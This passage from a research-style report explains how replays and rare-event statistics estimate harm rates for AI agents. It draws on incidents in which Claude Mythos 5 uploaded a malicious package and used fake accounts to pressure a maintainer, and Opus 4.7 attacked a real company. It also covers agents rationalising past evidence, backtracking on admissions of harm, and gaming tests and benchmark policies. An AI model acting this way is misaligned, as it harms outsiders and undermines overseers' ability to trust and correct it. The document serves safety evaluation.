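| Fully correlated decisions | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The replays cover only the first window, where all three assumptions give the same result, so the data can't show which is right. Anthropic describes both extremes and is unsure which is more likely.

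A fairly small number of longer replays could rule out the bottom row. Suppose engineers ran 100 replays for 20 actions each. About 95 would get through the first window without stopping. Under full correlation, none of those 95 would stop in the second window, but if decisions were independent, the chance of that happening would be less than 1 percent. Distinguishing the top two rows is much harder because the stopping rates among the remaining runs in the second window would be 5.5 and 5.2 percent, and a clear difference would appear only after many more windows.

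The rate might also change as the run goes on. Seeing more signs that the company is real could make the model more likely to stop, while having already continued the attack could make it less likely to. In a long replay, a tool simulator has to invent most of those signs, so the result would depend more and more on the simulator.

### Evidence that changed the model's words more than its actions

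In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that the internet was simulated. If it acted only because of that belief, evidence that the internet was real should have made it stop.

Anthropic tested this by replaying five turns from two points, one where the model was exploring its connection and another where it was about to commit to uploading the package. The researchers edited the preceding turn, or inserted a new one, to make the internet look more real or more obviously simulated, for example by adding details of genuine or fake security certificates.

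At the second point, signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it took actions outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of replays, whichever evidence it saw. At the first point, it took such actions in 74 to 89 percent of replays, depending on the condition. In one replay, the model wrote that PyPI looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

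Uncertainty about whether the repository is real is a poor defence of the model's actions, given how harm probability is defined. If there is a 10 percent chance that the repository is real, uploading the package has roughly a 10 percent chance of putting malicious code in front of real people, which is far above any sensible threshold. Mythos 5 sometimes put the chance of real harm at about that level when the researchers interrupted it with questions. When they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 percent of the time.

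An unambiguous statement had a much stronger effect. The researchers added one line to a tool result saying that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line added, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

A statement's effect depended on its position as well as its content. In another set of replays, the researchers inserted a message telling the model to interact only with systems named in its task. They varied how many turns the model took between the message and the point where they measured its behaviour.

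| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. Anyone using replays to test a new instruction should therefore put it where it would appear in real use. If the airline inserted its reminder to look up bookings just before the cancellation, it could greatly overestimate the effect of the same words at the start of a long conversation. The airline might also consider a check that runs immediately before each cancellation, since a fresh reminder seems to work best.

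Replays of a third incident showed a different cause. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name closely resembled that of its fictional target. In its reasoning, the model already described the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model acted against the company's system in about 69 percent of unedited replays, and in about 67 percent when the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 percent, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behavior depended on permission, and varying only how real the company looked would not have revealed this.

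### What the prefix contributes

All these replays start partway through a run, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the misbehaviour may come from the model continuing harmful conduct already in the transcript. This concern is strongest for the 5.5 percent result, because that replay began after the internal model had taken several hundred actions of intrusion. It is weaker for the replays that varied how real the internet looked to Mythos 5, because those began at actions 58 and 67 of 1,881, before the model had committed to uploading the package. In both cases, the rate shows what the model would do from the starting point, but not how often a fresh run would reach that point.

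The edits and simulated tool results also can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and language models graded most of the output. The researchers trust comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates, which can differ between experiments. From the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, it acted outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of five-turn replays in one experiment and proceeded in about 77 percent of single-turn replays in another. Extra turns should only give a model more opportunities to act, so the two experiments must have counted different things.

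### The UK AISI incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise from July 2026 in which the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

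The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Avoiding harm here depended on the luck of someone else stepping in. UK AISI writes that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, narrowly prevented harm. To estimate the probability of harm, an analyst would need to know how often maintainers of similar projects catch such changes, which replaying the agent can't show.

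UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the institute's follow-up study. The replays themselves come from Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, who edited the summary that replaces an agent's earlier history when a run gets too long. The procedure had four steps:

1. Produce a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, and replace misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones.
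2. Add up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet.
3. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a tool simulator that had no internet access.
4. Separately, give the model the same summary and ask whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

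Once the researchers had added about four statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. With so few replays, the true rate with that section added could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

These results look worse than Anthropic's, where a single clear line stopped the upload. Part of the difference may be due to definitions, since Järviniemi and colleagues counted a model as continuing if it completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action. Their replays also began later in an attack, when the malicious code was ready to submit, and ran for 50 turns. As a replay went on, the added statements were further back in the transcript, which the reminder experiment suggests would weaken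 their effect. Even the models that stopped typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

The incident shows how much a prefix can change a model's behavior. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 fresh runs (21 percent). But when a replay began with the attack under way, it continued in all 25 attempts with the 16 added statements. It stopped in most attempts only when the summary also told it not to attack. The two rates are only roughly comparable because they measure different conduct. The fresh runs also weren't fully independent, since one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

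The gap between the model's answers and its actions is a strong argument for replays. Asking a model what it would do takes far fewer resources than replaying a run, but someone who only asked Mythos 5 about this attack would have expected it to stop. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar gaps in five of the six other models they compared, including models from OpenAI. The size of the gap depended on the question, and when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, clear gaps remained in just three models.

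The researchers also examined the reasons the models gave for calling the maintainer simulated. Mythos 5 often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers' projects contain one too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and therefore supported continuing. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

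### Replays with newer models

Anthropic also replayed its incidents with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from four points in the transcripts. The table shows approximately how often each model backed off. The first three rows each cover a single turn, and the last covers up to 10 actions.

| Point in the transcript | Model from the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
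| Mythos 5 is about to commit to the upload | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| The internal model turns to neighbouring systems | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |
| The internal model recognises a real company | 5.5% | 0% | 14% |

Mythos 5.1 did better than the original model at every point, but it still continued in about 86 percent of replays that started where the internal model had stopped. Opus 5 always backed off in the first row and never did in the last, so a developer who replayed only one of these transcripts could have concluded that it always backs off or that it never does.

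A new model might also never have reached these points on its own. In a replay, it has to continue from another model's reasoning and mistakes, and its single next turn is weak evidence of how it would behave over a whole run. So Anthropic also ran newer models through rebuilt scenarios from the start, and they again did harm less often than Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues found one model, Claude Opus 5.5, that never continued the attack in their replays. They also built 100 simulated hacking exercises that could tempt an agent to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none.

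Those are large improvements within Anthropic's models, but it isn't clear what caused them. The newer models were much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations.

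Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that correctly infers that its surroundings are fake may attack because it sees no harm in doing so. In 89 percent of the simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of their main replay results for a similar reason. OpenAI's simulated conversations aroused far less suspicion, but a 50-turn replay gives the model many more simulated results to examine than their single new turn did.

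### How replay changed Anthropic's first account

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was that Claude regularly called the internet simulated in its reasoning.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote. The replays were important evidence for this change. If belief in a simulation had been driving Mythos 5, the evidence that made it doubt the simulation should also have made it attack less often.

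But replays can't show what the model believed. A model that sincerely misreads the evidence and one that knowingly makes excuses could behave the same way in every replay. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, although its tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak hints of doubts the model had not written down.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. UK AISI's researchers are also sharing their transcripts with METR. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. The 5.5 percent result is harder for outsiders to check because it came from an internal model, which they would need to continue the replays beyond 10 actions.

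## Estimating how often near misses would end in harm

In the incident replays, the models misbehaved so often that a few dozen replays were enough to give a useful estimate of the rate. Most near misses are harder to measure because they would lead to harm less often. The airline's agent might pay one improper refund in several thousand requests, and an agent with access to hospital records might cause a disaster once in a million runs. At such rates, a developer who counts harms in replays will usually find none.

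### What a clean record shows

Suppose the airline reviews 2,000 transcripts in which a customer claims to have booked the same day, and finds no improper refunds. (All the airline and hospital figures in this section are invented.) If the true rate of harm is p and the runs are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent at p = 0.15 percent and lower at higher rates, so the airline can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.15 percent.

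In general, zero harms in n runs give an upper bound of about

3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The bound is weak. At 100,000 requests a year, a rate of 0.15 percent would mean 150 improper refunds, and the clean record doesn't rule that out. To bring the bound down to 0.012 percent, the airline would need 25,000 transcripts without an improper refund. If the true rate were 0.012 percent, the airline would almost certainly find at least one improper refund in that many transcripts, because they would include three on average.

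### Splitting the rate into two factors

The clean record contains more information than the count of harms uses. Suppose that in 240 of the 2,000 transcripts (12 percent), the agent cancelled without looking up the booking. An improper refund requires both an unchecked cancellation and a false claim, so

harm rate = P(unchecked) × P(false claim | unchecked).

If 1 claim in 1,000 is false, the harm rate is 0.12 × 0.001, or 0.012 percent. That is less than a tenth of the bound from the rule of three, and calculating it requires only the same transcripts and the rate at which customers make false claims. The NRC splits the risk of core damage in a similar way.

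Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the second factor, the rate of false claims. With 240 cases, the airline can put the share of unchecked cancellations between about 10.6 and 13.4 percent. If it estimated the rate of false claims by checking 5,000 past claims and finding 5 false ones, the true rate could be from about 0.3 to 2.3 per 1,000, which puts the harm rate between 0.004 and 0.028 percent. If the airline had checked only 1,000 claims and found none false, applying the rule of three to the second factor would give an upper bound on the harm rate of 0.12 × 0.003, or 0.036 percent, which is still about a quarter of the original bound. Checking old claims against a database also takes far less effort than running an agent thousands of times.

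The calculation assumes that the agent skips the lookup as often for false claims as for true ones. That could easily be wrong, because a dishonest customer might write more urgently and hurry the agent into cancelling, or might sound suspicious and prompt it to check. The table shows how the estimate changes if the agent skips the lookup more or less often for false claims, with 1 false claim per 1,000 requests throughout.

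| Share of false claims the agent fails to check | Improper refunds per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 12%, the same as for true claims | 12 |
| 60% | 60 |
| 100% | 100 |

Correlation could make the true rate eight times the estimate. But even if the agent never checked a false claim, the rate could not exceed 0.1 percent, because there cannot be more improper refunds than false claims. If the airline trusts its figure for false claims, this worst case still gives a lower upper bound than the rule of three.

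To measure the correlation, the airline can turn the formula around:

harm rate = P(false claim) × P(unchecked | false claim).

The airline can find, say, 50 past conversations in which the database contradicts the customer, replay each one 20 times, and count how often the agent skips the lookup. The 1,000 replays come from only 50 conversations, so the airline should use 50 as its sample size when it calculates the margin of error.

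### Making the rare condition common

Replaying the cancellation with an old booking date is already a simple case of importance sampling, a standard way to estimate rare events. The analyst draws runs from an altered distribution q, in which harm is common, and then gives each run a weight to correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability of run x under real conditions and q(x) is its probability under the altered ones, the estimate from n runs is

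(1/n) Σ harm(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose the airline replays 1,000 conversations and gives exactly half of them an old booking date. False claims now make up 50 percent of runs instead of 0.1 percent, so each of those runs gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the agent pays 60 improper refunds, the estimate is 60 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.012 percent again. The typical error from the limited number of replays is about 12 percent of the estimate. Plain sampling would need roughly 570,000 requests to get an error that small.

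This form of importance sampling suits agents because the analyst changes only the conditions. The weight depends on how common false claims are, and the model's own probabilities cancel out, so the method works even if another company runs the model and reveals nothing about its internals. But any error in the assumed rate of false claims changes the estimate by the same factor. If the true rate is 3 in 1,000 instead of the assumed 1 in 1,000, the estimate will be a third of what it should be, however many replays the airline runs.

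### When the conduct itself is rare

Changing the booking date helps much less if the agent skips the lookup only once in 10,000 runs. The analyst then has to make the agent's own choices more dangerous by drawing runs from a modified model, called the proposal. To weight a run, the analyst takes each token the model wrote, divides its probability under the original model by its probability under the proposal, and multiplies these ratios together.

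Research on language models started with a much smaller problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied how often a random input would make a particular token the top choice of a model with one to four layers. The researchers used about 4.3 billion samples per input distribution to measure the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then tested methods for estimating those probabilities with only 65,536 model calls each. Importance sampling did best, but fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating into its tail also beat plain sampling.

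*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model's answers to the same request vary. The researchers asked five chat models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of them when it gave its single most likely answer, but when it answered each question 10,000 times, it complied at least once on 74 percent. To estimate these small probabilities more efficiently, the researchers built an unsafe proposal by adding a vector to the model's internal activity to push the model away from refusing. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

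They also found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability enormously. One of 25 rewordings of a question raised the estimate for the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is too small to check with 10,000 samples, but the difference is so large that the exact figure hardly matters. An airline that replayed one conversation a million times would learn very little about the risk with the next customer, who will phrase the request differently. It would do better to spread its replays over many conversations.

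In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a procedure much like replay to estimate how often a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories would write something very hard to read. The procedure cuts a finished text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result according to a rule that favours unusual texts. The researchers repeated this while varying how strongly the rule favoured unusual texts, then combined the samples.

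Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of rare events in texts of up to 50 tokens. They train the proposal by rewarding it for moving towards the event and penalising it for differing from the original model. The reward can be for something that often accompanies the event. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting data, for example, they suggest rewarding any attempt to delete data. The final estimate uses samples that were not used in training.

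They tested the method on 319 events with probabilities down to 1 in a billion, such as whether a particular word would appear in a text. Once trained on 38,400 texts, the proposal needed only 128 samples per estimate. On GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95 percent of estimates typically came within a factor of 15 of the truth. That margin is wide, but narrow enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in a billion from one of 1 in a million. For single words that rare, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. For events that required several words, it was more efficient than plain sampling only when they were rarer than about 1 in 30,000. The same paper reports that the sampler from Dorman and colleagues found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

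### Missing a route to failure

Importance sampling can be badly wrong without any sign of trouble. Suppose the airline's agent skips the lookup once in 10,000 runs, half the time because it trusts the customer and half the time because the lookup tool fails and it gives up. The proposal makes the agent very trusting, but also slightly more persistent with its tools.

| Route to a skipped lookup | Original probability | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
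|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the customer | 1 in 20,000 | 10% | 0.0005 |
| Gives up after the tool fails | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 |

In 1,000 runs of the proposal, the agent would skip the lookup about 100 times because it trusted the customer. The chance of seeing even one run where it gave up on the tool would be only 1 in 1,000. The analyst would almost always get an estimate of 1 in 20,000, half the true value, and repeating the exercise would give nearly the same answer. If such a run did appear, its weight of 50 would push the estimate to about 5 percent, or 500 times too high. The method is unbiased only because the frequent underestimates and rare overestimates balance on average over a huge number of repetitions.

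Many analysts check the quality of importance sampling by how much the weights vary. Here, every observed weight would be 0.0005, so the check would reveal no problem. Yang and colleagues warn that weights from observed runs cannot show whether the proposal covers routes nobody has seen. Engineers who estimate the reliability of structures and machines face the same problem. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, describe how a method that keeps updating one proposal can converge on one way of failing and miss the others. They use several proposals at once and spread them out. For the airline, that could mean one proposal in which the agent trusts customers, one in which it gives up on tools, and one that mixes in ordinary runs.

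Long runs make the problem worse because a run's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the proposal made each token 1 percent more likely than the original model did, the weight after 1,000 tokens would be about 1/21,000. Small, uneven differences between the two models can therefore leave one run with more weight than all the others combined.

### Near misses as stages on the way to harm

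Splitting avoids a proposal altogether. The analyst divides the path to harm into stages, and restarts the runs that get furthest. Suppose an agent that merges duplicate patient records for a hospital can destroy the whole database only by passing through six stages:

1. A merge fails, and the agent decides to delete the duplicates instead.
2. It works on the live database and not on the test copy.
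3. It writes a command that would delete every record.
4. It does not check how many records the command covers.
5. It runs the command.
6. The hospital's backup turns out to be unusable.

The probability of the disaster is

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 2) × P(4 | 3) × P(5 | 4) × P(6 | 5).

If each of the six factors is 0.1, the product is one in a million. The analyst starts 1,000 runs. About 100 reach the first stage, and the analyst saves a snapshot of each at that point. The analyst then starts another 1,000 runs from these snapshots, saves snapshots of those that reach the second stage, and so on. A run in which the agent deletes everything and the backup works is a near miss, and so are many of the runs that stop a stage or two earlier. Plain counting would record all of these runs as harmless, but splitting uses them as starting points for more runs.

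With 1,000 independent runs at a stage, the relative variance of its estimated probability is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. For the product of six such estimates it is

1.009⁶ − 1 ≈ 0.055,

and the square root of that gives a relative error of about 23 percent. The whole exercise takes 6,000 partial runs. Plain sampling would need about 18 million full runs for the same precision.

Real runs won't do quite this well because they aren't independent. The 1,000 runs at the second stage come from about 100 snapshots, and by the sixth stage most of the surviving runs may descend from a handful of the original ones. If those few shared something unusual, such as an odd error message, all the later estimates would depend on it. Repeating the procedure from the start several times shows how much the answer varies.

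Restarted runs also need new random numbers. Copies restored from one snapshot with the same seed repeat one another, so the extra copies add no information. The rest of the environment must match the snapshot. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which uses splitting to study failures in communication networks, has the simulator save everything needed for a restart whenever a run reaches a new level.

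*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* fixes its levels in advance, as in the hospital example, and the analyst has to choose them well. If the agent could also destroy the records by copying an old file over the database, it would do so without passing through the six stages, and the product of the stage probabilities would leave out that risk.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) uses a version of splitting that stays unbiased whatever the choice of levels. At regular points, the method sorts half-written texts into groups by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It copies texts in sparse groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. A bad choice of groups still makes the estimate noisy. For toxic stories with a probability of about 1 in 80,000,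 the best grouping was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping texts by how toxic they already were was 0.38 times as efficient, and random grouping 0.18 times. Early in a story there is usually nothing toxic to detect, so the better groupings relied on the model's internal activity at first. An agent's early steps may look just as harmless, which would make it hard to tell which runs to copy.

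The method also suits near misses because a company may later change its definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, their best groupings still gave estimates within about 2 percent of the reference. Two methods that had chosen their samples based on the original definition gave estimates roughly 60 percent too low.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets the levels automatically. It measures how close each case is to known failures, using a model's internal representation, and sets each level so that about a tenth of the cases pass. On altered images of handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than an older splitting method's. It also estimated how often users would get a chat model to break its safety rules, with an average error of 2.6 percent.

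Those results are less impressive than they sound. The reference values for the chat model were uncertain by about 28 percent, so an error of 2.6 percent means only that the estimate was close to a reference value that could itself be much further off. The events were also not very rare, since the digit classifier failed about 0.4 percent of the time and the attacks on the chat model succeeded 5 to 25 percent of the time. To make the second event rare, the researchers used the same two-factor calculation as the airline, multiplying the attack success rate by an assumed share of users who are attackers, such as 1 in 1,000. When they moved to a different style of attack without new labelled data, the error rose to about 42 percent. Their mathematical guarantee limits how far too high the estimate can be, but a safety team usually worries more about an estimate that is too low.

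Splitting can also work without access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies splitting to prompts, moving in steps towards prompts that produce more severe responses.

### Forecasting the worst conversation

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst conversation will be after release, when there will be far more conversations than there were in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a fixed query produces a given behaviour when the model answers it. For the airline, this would be the share of one conversation's replays in which the agent skips the lookup.

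Small elicitation probabilities add up. If queries 1 to n have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one occurrence is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 queries at 1 in 100,000 each, that is 63 percent. But a few queries often account for most of the risk, so the forecast concentrates on the largest values. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for high scores

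log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the top probability by the same factor. The table gives an invented example in which that factor is two-thirds.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
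|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have found nothing, but the forecast gives good reason to worry about a release that handles 100,000 queries. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent were. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

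The method assumes that users will send the same mix of queries after release as in the test. It relies on only ten scores, so one unusual query can tilt the line. In most of their experiments, the researchers did not measure the probability of any harmful answer. As a stand-in, they used the probability of one particular harmful text, which they could read directly from the model. Angell and colleagues replaced this stand-in with their importance-sampling estimates and could then predict the worst case among unseen rewordings of the same questions.

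### How to judge an estimate

An estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the two errors have different costs. If a developer believes that a risk is ten times smaller than it is, it may release a dangerous agent. If it believes the risk is ten times larger, it may waste effort on a minor fault. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

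An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, where lower is better. An estimate of zero has an infinite score, which is a problem because methods that search for rare inputs often find none. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers, which a developer would not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They compared a new splitting method with the best extrapolation method from the earlier work. When both kinds of error counted about equally, splitting was better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation could score better because it tended to overestimate.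 A hospital might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, while an airline choosing which of 50 minor faults to fix would want the less biased one.

### Which methods have reached agents?

| Work | Method | What the researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Importance sampling and extrapolation | One token from very small models |
| Parulekar and Liu | Splitting | One token from very small models |
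| Yang and colleagues | Importance sampling with a trained proposal | Texts of up to 50 tokens |
| Dorman and colleagues | Biased sampling with rewritten endings | Children's stories from a small model |
| Liu and colleagues | Splitting with weights | Stories and answers to harmful requests |
| Angell and colleagues | Importance sampling with a steered model | Single answers, without reasoning |
| Jones and colleagues | Extreme-value forecasts | Answers to single queries |
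| Wang and colleagues | Splitting with automatic levels | Digit images and recorded attacks of 20 turns |

None of these experiments involved an agent that used tools over many steps. The recorded attacks come closest because they are long conversations, but the chat model in them only wrote text. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, where a simulated user writes the replies. The formula multiplies the weights of all the turns, but they leave testing it to future work.

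The replays of real agents by Anthropic and UK AISI used plain repetition, which works for rates of several percent. OpenAI's deployment simulation covers far more conversations, but it also relies on counting cases. For now, a developer that wants to estimate a lower rate for an agent should probably use the two-factor calculation and replays with changed conditions, neither of which needs access to the model's internals. Splitting looks like the most promising next step, because engineers already save snapshots of agents' environments and the method doesn't need importance weights over thousands of tokens. Importance sampling over the agent's own words seems much harder to extend to long runs.

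### The worst of many transcripts

A search for near misses usually ends with a list of the worst cases, and the cases at the top look worse than they are. Suppose analysts replay 1,000 transcripts 20 times each under a changed condition. The true chance of harm in a replay is 5 percent for 990 of the transcripts and 30 percent for the other 10. The analysts flag every transcript with at least 4 harmful replays.

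| | Flagged transcripts | Average harm rate in the first 20 replays | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transcripts | About 16 | 21% | 5% |
| Dangerous transcripts | About 9 | 32% | 30% |
| All flagged transcripts | About 25 | 25% | 14% |

The search found 9 of the 10 dangerous transcripts, but most of the transcripts it flagged are ordinary ones whose 20 replays ended in harm unusually often by chance. Reporting the 25 percent as a finding would overstate the danger by a factor of nearly two.

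The remedy is to replay the flagged transcripts again and use only the new results. Replaying each one 100 times would take 2,500 replays, compared with 20,000 for the first round. The estimated rate of harm would fall to about 5 percent for the ordinary transcripts and stay near 30 percent for the dangerous ones. The analysts should not combine the two rounds, because these transcripts were flagged based on their first 20 replays.

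The same thing happens when analysts try many conditions and report the most harmful, or test many reminders and report the most effective. Angell and colleagues faced this problem when they picked the most harmful of 25 rewordings of a question. They then sampled new answers to the most harmful rewordings in the ordinary way, and the new rates agreed with the estimates. Extreme-value forecasts are especially prone to the problem because they use only the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues largely avoided it by reading probabilities from the model, but an airline that ranked conversations on 20 replays each would be fitting its line mostly to chance variation.

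Fresh replays of the flagged transcripts correct their estimated rates of harm but don't measure the rates for the rest. Suppose a screen flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts, and fresh replays put the flagged ones' average chance of harm at 10 percent, which makes 100 expected harms. If the other 99,000 have an average chance of only 0.1 percent, they add another 99. Analysts also have to replay a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate the total.

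## Training on near misses without overfitting

Once the airline has found the situations in which its agent skips a needed check, it can train the model on them. Training could make the agent skip the check more often if the reward favours skipping it. It could also be useless if the agent learns to do the check only in replays.

### Why outcome rewards favour luck

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Developers often base the reward on the outcome. Suppose the airline's agent earns 1 point for a correct final state and nothing for a wrong one, and loses 0.01 for each lookup because lookups take time. If 1 in 1,000 customers misstates the booking date, the average rewards are

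look up first: 1 − 0.01 = 0.990

skip the lookup: 1 − 0.001 = 0.999.

Training therefore favours skipping. More data would not change this, because these are already the true averages. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) defines such a conflict generally as one where the agent could do the task within the rules, but some way of breaking them earns more reward than any way of following them.

The agent would also rarely encounter the loss. GRPO, a common method, samples several runs of the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In 999 of every 1,000 tasks, the customer is honest and a run without the lookup scores higher than one with it.

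Similar conduct also scores well on public benchmarks. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which an airline agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation. It then cancelled that reservation and another without checking whether the passenger had already flown. The run received full marks because the benchmark's expected outcome included the cancellations. Across 50 tasks, the agent broke the policy 29 times.

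Models sometimes write about this kind of gap in the grading. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. In 42 percent of them, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check the constraint. But episodes with any argument for getting around a constraint fell from 3.4 percent of the total early in training to 2.0 percent late in training, so the rewards were not obviously making the habit worse.

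### Averaging the reward over replays

A luck-corrected reward scores conduct by its average result over the conditions the agent had not checked:

R(a) = Σ w(c) × r(a, c),

where r(a, c) is the reward for conduct *a* under condition *c*, and w(c) is the weight that the developer gives that condition. For the airline, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the facts that the agent had not seen when it cancelled, such as the booking date.
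2. Replay the run with a booking from this morning and with one from last week.
3. Average the two rewards using the chosen weights, and train on the result instead of the original reward.

If the agent cancelled without looking up the booking, engineers can apply the same cancellation to a copy of the database with the old date. If it did look up the booking, they have to let it continue from the new lookup result, since a good agent will respond to the date.

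Let w be the weight on old bookings. Skipping the lookup now earns 1 − w and looking up the booking earns 0.99, so training favours the lookup if w is above 1 percent. At the true rate of 0.1 percent, it still favours skipping. Averaging removes the luck of a single run, but it doesn't correct a reward that penalises lookups too heavily. If 1 point stands for a $300 refund, the 0.01-point penalty is equivalent to $3, while a lookup probably costs the airline less than a cent.

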